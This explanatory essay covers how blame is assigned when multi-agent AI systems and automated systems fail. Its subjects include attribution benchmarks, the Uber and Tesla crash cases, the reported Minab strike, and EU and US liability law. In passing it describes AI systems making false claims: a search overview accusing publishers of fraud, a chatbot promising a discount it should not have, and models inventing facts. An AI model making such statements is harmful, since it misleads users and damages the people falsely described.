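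Both explanations of the disagreement are probably right, but about different runs. In some runs, the experts disagree because they lack information or apply different rules. In others, several agents contributed to the failure, and choosing one to blame is a matter of convention. Nobody has measured how common each kind is, but an experiment could. Several experts would label the same complete logs under one definition, and researchers would then rerun each task once for each step the experts named, with that step corrected. If only one expert's correction made the run succeed, the other experts were wrong. If two different corrections each made it succeed, the experts were disagreeing about the tie-breaking rule. If no correction worked, the failure had no single cause.

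Chen and colleagues' benchmark already makes this possible, since it lets researchers restart a run from any step. In their own method, they correct a suspected step and then check only the next three. They chose this limit because they had found that many failures come from the design of the whole system, so even a good correction may not lead to success. This finding counts against the idea that every failure has a single culprit, although they name one for every run in their benchmark.

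### How good are the current methods?

Newer methods do better than GPT-4o did in 2025, but still often name the wrong step. Xia and colleagues have a model propose a culprit and then review the proposal three times, using a different prompt each time. They use the reviews to train the model further. Wang and colleagues first have a model draw a graph of which steps depended on which.

| Method | Test | Right agent | Right step |
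|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best results | Who&When, all logs | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Xia and colleagues, best model | Who&When, short logs | 69.05% | 38.10% |
| Wang and colleagues, average of six models | Who&When, short logs | – | 44.79% |
| Wang and colleagues, average of six models | Who&When, long logs | – | 20.69% |
| Chen and colleagues, with reruns | Their own 220 runs | 66.7% | 33.3% |

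The rows aren't strictly comparable. Wang and colleagues gave their models the correct answer to the task, which makes mistakes easier to spot, while Xia and colleagues did not. Xia and colleagues' percentages are also consistent with a test set of only 42 runs, in which case each run would be worth 2.4 points. Still, the drop from short logs to long ones is large, and people most need help with the long ones.

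Xia and colleagues found that the methods often wrongly attributed failures to agents that check or retrieve information late in a run. Earlier mistakes first become visible there, so a model may identify the place where a problem appeared as its source. Some of these attributions might still be correct under Chen and colleagues' rule, since a verifier that lets a mistake through has failed at its job.

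Other failures don't show up in any one agent's part of the log. Two agents may each do something sensible that conflicts with what the other did. *VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) therefore has a model first check whether the whole run contains a certain type of error, and only then identify which agents were responsible, with more than one allowed. This made models better at recognising types of error, but not always at naming agents. On Who&When, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score rose from 11.94 to 13.33 for types of error and fell from 55.56 to 43.25 for agents, on a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed and false accusations.

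### Who is never a suspect?

All these studies start with a list of agents, or similar modules, and attribute the failure to one of them. In the teams that an algorithm assembled for Who&When, every agent ran on GPT-4o. The recycling expert and the validation expert were the same model with different instructions, so blaming one of them largely means blaming its instructions and its place in the team. The list includes only agents, so it leaves out whoever wrote those instructions.

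The same is true of tools and sources. To label a run, the experts sometimes had to visit the websites an agent had used to find out whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. Even when it was missing, they had to name an agent. A developer who took that label literally might rewrite that agent's instructions when the agents needed a better source.

Failures are also hard to blame on the division of labour. Zhang and colleagues kept the final version of each assembled team and the log of its run, so the log begins after the algorithm had decided which agents to include. A coordinating agent that divides the work badly during the run can be blamed, and coordinators and planners accounted for 18 to 29 percent of failures in the runs that Chen and colleagues collected. But if the designer never gave any agent the job of checking prices, the log contains no step at which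 an agent failed to check them. In *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of research on teams of agents, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) make the general point that how a team collaborates affects which failures people can observe and attribute.

Dividing the system differently could change how often experts agree. Suppose two experts disagree about which agent failed in 21 of 100 runs, and in 10 of these one names the researcher and the other the verifier. If the designer had given both jobs to a single agent, the experts would disagree in only 11 runs, even though they understood the failures no better. The number of steps also depends on how the log is divided. The long logs in Who&When have 51.6 steps on average, according to Wang and colleagues, but Chen and colleagues count only 28.8 calls to a language model in them, because the logs split the choice of the next speaker into several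 steps. A method could therefore find the right call but name the wrong step within it.

Nushi and colleagues had taken more account of the designer's role. They suggested that people could also simulate changes to the architecture, such as letting the language model see the photograph, which might well have kept the blender on the cake out of the caption. Another of their photographs included a guitar. The detector could list only the 1,000 most common words in its training captions, and "guitar" wasn't one of them, so the caption was still unsatisfactory even after people had fixed all three components.

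## Where have accident investigators drawn the line?

People who label failed runs for a benchmark receive a log already divided into agents and steps, but accident investigators start without such a division. They can trace the causes of a death from a driver back to the driver's employer, then to the regulator and beyond. Every cause has its own causes, so investigators have to stop somewhere, and where they stop largely determines who gets the blame.

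### When does an investigator stop?

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied human error in industrial plants, described how investigators tend to work backwards from an accident until they reach something unusual that is familiar as an explanation and that somebody knows how to fix. They also stop when the evidence runs out. A worn brake pad is a likely stopping point because it is a well-known cause of crashes and any garage can replace it. Pressure to deliver goods on time may have mattered just as much, but investigators are likely to give it less attention because it is there every day and nobody knows how to fix it.

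Which causes seem familiar and fixable depends on the investigator's job. In Halpern and Hitchcock's example, a traffic engineer and a sociologist name different causes for the same car crash. Similarly, a mechanic might stop looking for causes at the worn brake pads, and a fleet manager at the long gaps between inspections.

Investigators often stop at the operator. Leveson cites Rasmussen's explanation that it is hard to keep tracing causes back through a human. A metallurgist can work out how a bolt cracked, but a lapse of attention seems to begin with the person who had it. Leveson adds that people sometimes settle on a cause because it is politically acceptable. They may also settle on one because having an explanation is a relief. *The Need to Understand Why Things Go Wrong*, a book chapter on accident investigation, quotes Nietzsche's remark that "any explanation is better than none".

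Where investigators stop tracing causes also affects statistics. The NTSB told the US Senate that 36,560 people died on American roads in 2018, and that the large majority of these deaths can be directly linked to human error. This is true if we stop at the last thing a person did wrong, but someone was acting shortly before nearly every crash, so we can usually find a human error to stop at. Leveson distrusts similar figures for industrial accidents, partly because the records include operators' mistakes but not the many times operators prevented an accident.

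### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can take the blame despite having had little control over it. This protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish's cases include Three Mile Island and Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. Accounts of the crash concentrated on the pilots' mistakes. But automation had left the pilots with little practice at flying by hand at that altitude, and they had to take over just when the airspeed readings had become unreliable.

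*Moral crumple zones*, a post on Memex by the newspaper columnist John Naughton, also applies the idea to the safety driver of an Uber test car.

Some operators are at fault, and Elish's idea allows for this because it covers only people who take more blame than their control over the system justifies. If a drunk driver crashes a car that has automatic brakes, the brakes don't make the driver a scapegoat. To apply the idea, we need to know what the operator could see, how much time they had, and whether an ordinary person could do the job. A pilot with seconds to interpret contradictory instruments has a much better excuse than someone who had minutes and a clear view, and the Uber driver's case is harder to judge than either.

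### Tempe: the test driver and the company

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat behind the wheel to take over if the software made a mistake. The NTSB published its findings the following year in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). These were the main components:

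| Component | Who controlled it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Object classification | Uber | It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian |
| Path prediction | Uber | It discarded her earlier movements whenever her classification changed |
| Emergency braking | Uber | It waited for a second, and by then it was too late to avoid her |
| Volvo's own automatic braking | Volvo made it, and Uber switched it off | Nothing |
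| Safety driver | Uber employed her | She was looking down |
| Oversight of testing | Uber's managers, and the state of Arizona | Uber had no formal safety plan, and Arizona supervised the tests too little |

The software switched repeatedly between classifying Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each switch erased the record of her path, so the software kept treating her as newly detected. According to *Blind Spot*, a timeline of the crash from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the software treated her as stationary 1.5 seconds before impact and planned to swerve around her. It then detected that she was on a collision course.

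At that point the car should have braked hard. But Uber's engineers had worried about sudden stops for hazards that didn't exist, so they had made the software hold back any emergency braking for one second. If hard braking could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the car would sound an alert and slow down gently. Vasquez got the alert 0.2 seconds before impact.

That second greatly reduced how much braking could have slowed the car. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 40 miles per hour and was about 21 metres from Herzberg. Hard braking reduces a car's speed by about 7 metres per second every second. By a rough calculation, braking immediately would have cut the speed at impact to about 10 miles per hour, or somewhat more allowing for the time brakes take to respond. Braking just as hard one second later would have cut it only to about 37 miles per hour.

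Volvo's system could also have helped. Streetsblog USA reports that Uber disabled it because the company couldn't make it work with Uber's own software. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its system switched on. The simulated car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

Few of these components failed to meet their specifications. The braking software did what Uber had designed it to do. Uber's design also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, so even the failure to recognise one was partly a gap in the specification. Vasquez, however, broke a company rule against using a phone while driving. An investigator who checked each component against its specification would therefore find the clearest failure in the human, although her lapse was only one of several things that had to go wrong for the crash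 to happen.

The NTSB drew a wide boundary but ranked the factors within it. It said the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers, and failure to guard against *automation complacency*, people's tendency to stop watching a machine that nearly always works. They also included Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, put more emphasis on Uber, calling the crash the last link in a long chain of decisions by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority.

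Prosecutors brought criminal charges only against Vasquez. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down, which counts heavily against the idea that Vasquez was a moral crumple zone. Police found that her phone had been streaming a television show. Her lawyers said she was only listening to it and had been looking at work messages on another phone. If they were right, her employer's messaging was part of the distraction.

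People are bad at watching a car drive itself for hours, and Uber had made her job harder. Fortune (2019) reports that less than five months before the crash, the company had cut its crews from two people to one, while its competitor Cruise still used two. Uber had also removed or delayed both automatic systems that might have stopped the car, so her attention was the last safeguard. She deserved some blame, but it is hard to see why only she faced criminal punishment.

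### Benavides v. Tesla: a third of the fault

A year later, a similar crash led to a very different division of responsibility. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, steers and controls the speed but requires the driver to pay attention. McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction at about 60 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

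| Component | Who controlled it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | McGee | He looked away and kept his foot on the accelerator |
| Autopilot's speed control | Tesla, until the driver overrode it | It didn't brake, because pressing the accelerator overrides it |
| Driver monitoring | Tesla | It didn't get McGee to look at the road in time |
| Limits on where Autopilot works | Tesla | It worked on a road that Tesla hadn't designed it for |
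| Name, warnings and advertising | Tesla | McGee trusted the system more than he should have |

Tesla attributed the crash to McGee, arguing that he was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, that he had admitted responsibility, and that no car available in 2019 would have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs, Benavides's family and Angulo, wanted the jury to consider the whole product, including its name and the roads where Tesla let people use it. McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much and had expected the car to brake if something was in front of it.

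Tesla and the plaintiffs were imagining different corrections to the car. Tesla took it as given that McGee looked down, and asked whether better software would then have stopped the car. The plaintiffs asked whether he would have looked down at all if Autopilot had refused to work on that road or had watched him more closely. Each side could be right about its own question. A record of the car's speed and pedals can help answer Tesla's, but no record can settle what McGee would have done in a different car.

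On August 1, 2025, a federal jury in Miami found that the car's design was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately. It assigned 33 percent of the fault to Tesla and 67 percent to McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs and wasn't a defendant. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in *punitive damages*, which are meant to punish and deter. With a third of the fault, Tesla therefore had to pay about $243 million, or about three-quarters of the $329 million total award.

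Before the trial, the parties had agreed to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, but after the verdict they disagreed about which compensation to count. Tesla counted only its own share, which would cap the punitive damages at about $128 million and its total bill at about $170 million. The plaintiffs counted the whole $129 million, which made the cap $387 million, so it would not reduce the punitive award.

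In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla has said it will appeal, so the percentages and sums are not final.

The verdict is hard to fit into Elish's account. As Elish would predict, McGee received most of the blame as the human at the controls of an automated system. But the jury held the manufacturer responsible for a third, even though McGee had more control than Vasquez because his foot was on the accelerator. A jury that must give percentages has to decide the company's share, even if that share is zero, while a prosecutor can charge the driver without deciding it.

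### Minab: a strike without a published finding

The third case is much worse, and the public knows much less about it. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, near a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian deaths in war, puts it at 157 or more.

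Few other facts are established. Airwars notes that as of June the United States had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base. In September a fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by attacking indiscriminately. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the experts believe the school was the intended point of impact. That would rule out a stray missile but leave open why the school was chosen as a target. The US government rejected the mission's report.

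The Pentagon has investigated but had not published its findings as of November 26. According to Egypt Independent, members of Congress say that an officer from outside Central Command, the US command responsible for the Middle East, submitted a first version of the findings in April, and that Central Command has kept it since. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) cites an October Bloomberg report that officials intended to withhold the findings until after the November elections.

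The public's knowledge of the cause therefore comes from leaks. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's own software for preparing targets displayed alerts that the intelligence was old, but that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to check it again. The Decoder describes flaws in the military's targeting databases and a missed note identifying the site as a school. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) lists three factors from the unreleased review: outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's AI system.

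That system is Maven, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers choose targets. It reportedly used Claude, Anthropic's language model.

| Component | Who controlled it | Reported problem | What its owner has said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting databases | The Defense Intelligence Agency | The entry for the site was out of date | Its analysts do thorough work |
| Maven | Palantir made it, and the military ran it | Staff relied on it too much | There is no evidence that the software was at fault |
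| Claude | Anthropic made it, and the military used it | None specific to this strike | A human makes the final decision |
| Review of targets | Central Command | Officials ignored warnings | It has not released the findings |

Palantir's statement appears in Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Anthropic's position comes from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who also said he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, June 2026). Sources even differ on whose system Maven is. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) attributes it to Palantir, its maker, while a New York Times article reprinted in the Oman Observer as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* attributes it to a US intelligence agency, its user.

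The press reports seem to contradict each other about AI. In March, officials blamed the error on an ordinary human mistake and told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains why that was plausible. The military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. But the compound was a fixed site, probably on a list that Central Command had compiled over decades, and people would have reviewed it again in the day or two before the strike. By September, the reports listed reliance on AI among the causes.

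Both versions could be true. If "the AI" means a model that picks targets, it may have had nothing to do with a site that was already on the list. If it means the whole platform where officers saw the old entry, relying on it could have been a serious mistake even if the software worked perfectly. The online shop's refund also involved an outdated document, a system that passed it on and an employee who approved the result. CNN's sources may even support Palantir. If the alerts were part of Maven, the software displayed the right warning and people ignored it. If they were in a separate program, an investigator would want to know whether Maven displayed them too.

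Amodei's statement that a human makes the final decision describes who has authority, not whether that person had the time or information to decide well. The United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review targets. If officers had prepared this target well in advance, as Semafor suggests, the pace of the first day may not explain the error. But if an officer approved a summary that omitted the warnings, blaming that officer would be a clear example of Elish's crumple zone.

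Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, draws the line around the Pentagon as an institution. She points to American strikes on a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015, which killed at least 42 people, and on ten civilians there in 2021. The military made similar mistakes without the current AI systems, so removing the AI would not have removed the problem. This is a good argument against treating AI as the whole explanation, though AI could still have made such mistakes more likely. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI can speed up errors that come from unchallenged assumptions. He also said that militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent civilian harm and so don't get them. If so, Maven could have fully met its specification, and part of the fault may lie in what the Pentagon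 asked for.

### Which findings depend on the division?

In the Tempe crash, the ranking of causes depends on how the system is divided. The NTSB treated the driver, Vasquez, and her employer, Uber, as separate components and ranked her first. An investigator who treated Uber's test operation as one component, as people often do with an airline and its crew, would have ranked the operation first and mentioned Vasquez as the part of it that failed. The one-second delay and the direction of her gaze would be the same in either account, as would the conclusion that earlier braking would have made the impact much slower, because that depends only on speed and distance.

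The percentages in the Tesla case depend on which parties the jury considered. If it had also considered whoever designed the junction, any share of fault assigned to them would have reduced McGee's or Tesla's. Dividing Autopilot into more components would have raised Tesla's share under the Shapley value, but it need not have done so with the jury, which assigned fault to parties and could weigh their conduct as it liked. However the system is divided, McGee was pressing the accelerator and Autopilot was available on that road.

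Whether "the AI" was to blame in the Minab case depends on where the boundary is drawn, but most of the facts that don't depend on the boundary are still secret. An investigator with access to the records could find out what the entry for the site said, who saw the alerts and whether Claude processed anything about the school. The investigator could then ask whether the school would have stayed on the list if somebody had corrected the entry, or if an officer had acted on the warnings. The answers don't depend on where Palantir, Anthropic and the Pentagon prefer to draw the line. Until the Pentagon publishes them, each of the three can describe its own component as sound, and nobody outside can check.

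## Who is responsible when the components have different makers?

When several organisations each supply part of a system, any of them can blame the others for a failure. Philosophers worried about this problem long before language models existed, and lawmakers have since had to write rules for it.

### Many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the *problem of many hands* in government. People deserve blame for a harm only if they helped cause it and have no good excuse, such as ignorance or compulsion. In a large organisation, each person does a small part of the work, sees little of the rest and follows decisions that others made. So everyone may have an excuse, and then nobody deserves blame for a harm the organisation could easily have avoided.

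Thompson didn't accept that conclusion. He also rejected blaming whoever is in charge, because that person may not have known, and blaming everybody, because that treats a clerk who objected the same as the manager who overruled the objection. He preferred to consider each official's responsibility separately. Many excuses then look weaker, because an official who could have found out what a policy would do but never asked can't plead ignorance.

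The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to software in 1996. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its software had errors, its designers had left out hardware safeguards, and its maker was slow to believe the hospitals' complaints. Nissenbaum thought people also avoided accountability by treating bugs as inevitable and blaming the computer. She recommended *strict liability* for defective consumer software, under which the maker must pay even if nobody proves it was careless.

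*No One to Blame* (2026) lists nine kinds of condition under which accountability for AI cannot be achieved, including shared responsibility within an organisation and supply chains that span several organisations. "Cannot" is probably too strong, because although shared responsibility makes blame harder to assign, Thompson's method of examining each person's excuse still works if somebody has the records.

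### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias described a different problem in 2004, which could arise even if one person built, sold and operated a machine. He assumed that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires being able to predict its behaviour. Nobody can fully predict a machine that learns from its surroundings, and the machine can't bear responsibility itself, so there is a *responsibility gap* when it does harm. Most language models don't change their weights while people use them, but their developers can't predict every output either, so the argument also applies to these models.

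The assumption about control is the weakest point. Someone who lets an aggressive dog run loose can't predict whom it will bite, but is still responsible, because anyone could foresee that it might bite somebody. Likewise, a company that releases a model knowing that it sometimes invents facts can foresee that it will make false statements, though not which ones.

A responsibility gap can remain even when a developer takes care. Suppose a developer tests a model thoroughly, warns buyers about its remaining errors and adds sensible safeguards, but a rare error still hurts someone. If the risk was reasonable, the developer hardly deserves blame. The same is true of a careful driver whose tyre bursts, but few people see a responsibility gap in that case, and they instead call it an accident and ask who should pay.

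Responsibility can also come from a role. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out that a ship's captain is responsible for the passengers' safety before anything goes wrong. In the online shop, nobody had the job of removing old policy pages. If an employee had been given that job, we could ask whether they did it, without having to ask whether anyone had predicted the mistaken refund. The employee would need enough time and authority to do the job, or the role would only create another of Elish's moral crumple zones.

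Another reply is that blame has no fixed total to divide. If two people push a parked car off a cliff together, each may deserve as much blame as someone who did it alone. The Shapley value can't represent this, because its shares must add up to the whole. Compensation does have a fixed total, since the car's owner should get its price only once, so somebody has to divide the bill.

### When each firm sees only its own module

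A single employer can assign roles to everyone who works on a system. But an AI product may involve several firms, such as a model developer, a cloud host, a firm that builds an application and the business that uses it. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) call this an *algorithmic supply chain*. The results depend on how the firms' work combines, but each firm can see only a short way along the chain. Cobbe et al. call this limit the *accountability horizon*.

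Widder and Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 AI engineers and found that many didn't think the questions in ethics guidelines were theirs to answer. Engineers who build a module for general use needn't know what others will do with it, so they often left possible harms to people earlier or later in the supply chain. Hiding design decisions inside modules, as Parnas recommended, can also hide a danger when the modules belong to different firms. It isn't clear how typical these engineers are. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that researchers have documented relatively little about how the firms in these chains are connected.

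*Position is Power* (2025) explains that each organisation in the chain can add its own instructions to a language model but can see only those it added. Suppose a pharmacy runs a chatbot on another firm's platform, and neither firm can see the other's instruction. The platform limits answers to 60 words, and the pharmacy asks for the dose first and then any warnings. Both instructions are reasonable, but when a customer asks about a medicine with a complicated dose, the answer reaches the limit before the warning.

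*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) recommends allocating responsibility according to each firm's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. This is sensible, but different firms can meet different criteria. The pharmacy knew that the medicine was dangerous, while the platform controlled the word limit. Either could have prevented the harm, the pharmacy by testing long answers and the platform by telling its customers about the limit.

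### What the EU's AI Act requires of each firm

The European Union's AI Act (2024) deals with the problem by giving specific firms specific duties. It defines an *AI system* as a machine-based system that has some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. A *general-purpose AI model* can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and developers can build it into many systems. A model becomes part of a system only when somebody adds other components, such as a user interface.

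The *provider* is the firm that develops a system or model and puts it on the market under its own name, and the *deployer* is whoever uses the system professionally. The heaviest duties concern *high-risk* systems, such as software that ranks job applicants.

| Firm | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model, and tell firms that build on it what it can and can't do |
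| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage its risks, check its data, and design it so that people can oversee it |
| Supplier of a component for a high-risk system | Agree in writing what information, access and help the provider will get |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep its logs |

Legislators amended the EU AI Act in 2026, and the changes took effect on July 27. For many high-risk systems, the duties now begin only in 2027 or 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), include AI models among the components whose suppliers must make a written agreement. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

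A firm becomes the provider of a system it didn't build if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants would be the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's maker would no longer be the provider of that system, but would still have to hand over documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and allow testing.

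The maker can avoid even this by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. Such a statement resembles an assumption of use in car engineering, but a car supplier must also show that its component is safe if the assumption holds.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that a firm that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that the original training took. This threshold is easy to check but is a poor measure of danger, since a brief period of extra training can remove a model's safeguards.

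### What is a safety component?

An AI system can also be high-risk because it is a *safety component* of a product that needs an outside safety assessment. It is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the old definition was unclear and might have covered too many systems. Under the amended text, a system that only adds convenience or improves performance isn't a safety component.

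The provider determines a system's purpose, but a system whose failure would endanger health and safety counts as a safety component whatever the provider calls it. For example, a robot lawnmower's route planner might exist only to save battery power, but it would still be a safety component if a wrong route could take the blades across a pavement.

SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* reports that the amendments removed machinery from the direct application of the AI Act. The Commission will instead add AI requirements to the separate rules on machinery. A lawnmower maker that wants information from the supplier of its AI model therefore shouldn't rely on the AI Act to get it.

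### A defective model in another firm's machine

Compensation depends on other laws. The most important for products is the EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It applies to products that firms place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026, while the 1985 directive still covers earlier ones. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

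Software is a product under the Directive. A component is any tangible or intangible item built into or connected to a product, including a digital service the product needs to function. A component in the legal sense can therefore be any size, as it can in engineering, but operators and procedures don't count as components.

The recitals (explanatory paragraphs) at the start of the European Union's Directive, *liability for defective products* (2024), address Matthias's problem almost directly. Under them, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

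Suppose a company sells a robot lawnmower that uses another firm's model to recognise people. The model often misses people who are lying down, and a mower injures the hand of a neighbour asleep on the grass. The neighbour's losses are €60,000.

The mower maker is liable for defective components that it built into the mower. The model maker is also liable if the model was defective and made the mower defective. The two makers are then liable *jointly and severally*, meaning that the neighbour can claim the whole sum from either of them but collect it only once. If a maker is outside the EU, its importer is liable as well.

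The model maker has a defence if it proves that the defect came from the mower's design or from the mower maker's instructions. For example, the model maker may have specified a camera height of 30 centimetres and the mower maker put the camera at 15. A written assumption of use would then be valuable evidence. Either maker can also escape liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time was not enough to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, not the firm's own, so the defence would probably fail for a firm that never tried the model on people lying down.

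Who pays in the end depends on the details:

| What happened | Whom the neighbour can claim from | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| The model misses people who are lying down | Either maker | Both may share it, under national law |
| The same, but the model maker is a small firm and the mower maker has waived its claims against it | Either maker | The mower maker, if it paid the neighbour |
| The model is sound, but the mower maker put the camera too low | The mower maker | The mower maker |
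| Volunteers published the faulty model as free software | The mower maker | The mower maker |
| A dealer retrained the model without permission, which caused the defect, and resold the mower | Mainly the dealer | Mainly the dealer |

The waiver in the second row is available only to software firms with fewer than 50 employees and modest finances. It is meant to protect innovation, and it doesn't reduce what the neighbour can claim, because no contract can limit what a maker owes an injured person.

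The Directive also has wide gaps. It protects people but not companies, and it covers death, injury, property damage and loss of data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so it would not have helped the online shop recover its $300.

### How American law differs

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, and courts have not settled when software counts as a product. Under the usual rule for components, which the American Law Institute restated in 1998, a supplier is liable if the component itself is defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in integrating it and the integration made the product defective. A model maker could therefore be liable for helping to integrate a sound model badly into a mower. Under the EU Directive, the neighbour would have to show that the model was defective.

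States also differ on joint liability. In many, a defendant usually pays only its own percentage of the compensation, as in *Benavides*. Under the EU Directive, a third party's carelessness doesn't reduce what a manufacturer owes, so a bystander in a similar case could claim full compensation from the carmaker.

### Who made the statement?

On May 28, 2026, a Munich court had to decide who was responsible for a false statement that no person had written. Two related publishing companies objected to Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above some search results. Google's autocomplete had suggested searching for one company's name with the German word for "scam". The overview for that search confirmed the suspicion, accusing the publishers of luring customers into subscriptions and operating under changing names. According to the judgment, LG München I (2026), the source listed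 first was a law firm's warning about someone else, and it didn't mention the publishers.

Google argued that it had only displayed other people's information, that users could check the links, and that it was liable only after notice of an obvious violation. The court disagreed and granted an interim injunction. It held that the overview was Google's own statement because it had its own wording and structure and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google had also introduced the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms. The court reasoned that the publishers couldn't sue the websites' authors, who had never made the statement, so limiting Google's liability to obvious violations would have left some victims without adequate protection.

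The court in effect treated the overview as one component with one owner. Because Google ran both the search software and the language model, the court didn't have to decide which had confused the companies. A small website that rented its model from another firm would be a harder case. The website would have chosen to offer summaries but might have no influence over the algorithms, so the court's two reasons for holding Google liable would apply to different firms.

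German law on this question isn't settled. Google said it would appeal the Munich ruling, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, lists decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm that accept similar liability, and sees the courts converging. But on June 1 a Berlin court decided the other way in a case about trademarks and unfair competition, reasoning that users understand such overviews as summaries of other people's websites. The law firm Grünecker, in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), finds Berlin's approach more realistic and warns that Munich's could lead providers to restrict too much. The Munich court has the better argument when an overview makes a claim that appears on none of the websites, because the overview is then not summarizing them.

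In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for information that somebody else provides. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, argues that AI overviews are different because the AI rewrites what it finds. He thinks the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it, as a tribunal effectively did when Air Canada's chatbot wrongly promised a customer a discount. The airline had argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. Schneier's rule would prevent a company from avoiding responsibility by treating software it deploys as separate from the company. The rule doesn't determine what the company could then recover from the software's maker.

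### The law that Europe withdrew

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive. It would have made it easier to sue people whose careless development or use of AI caused harm, including harms that product liability doesn't cover, such as discrimination. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

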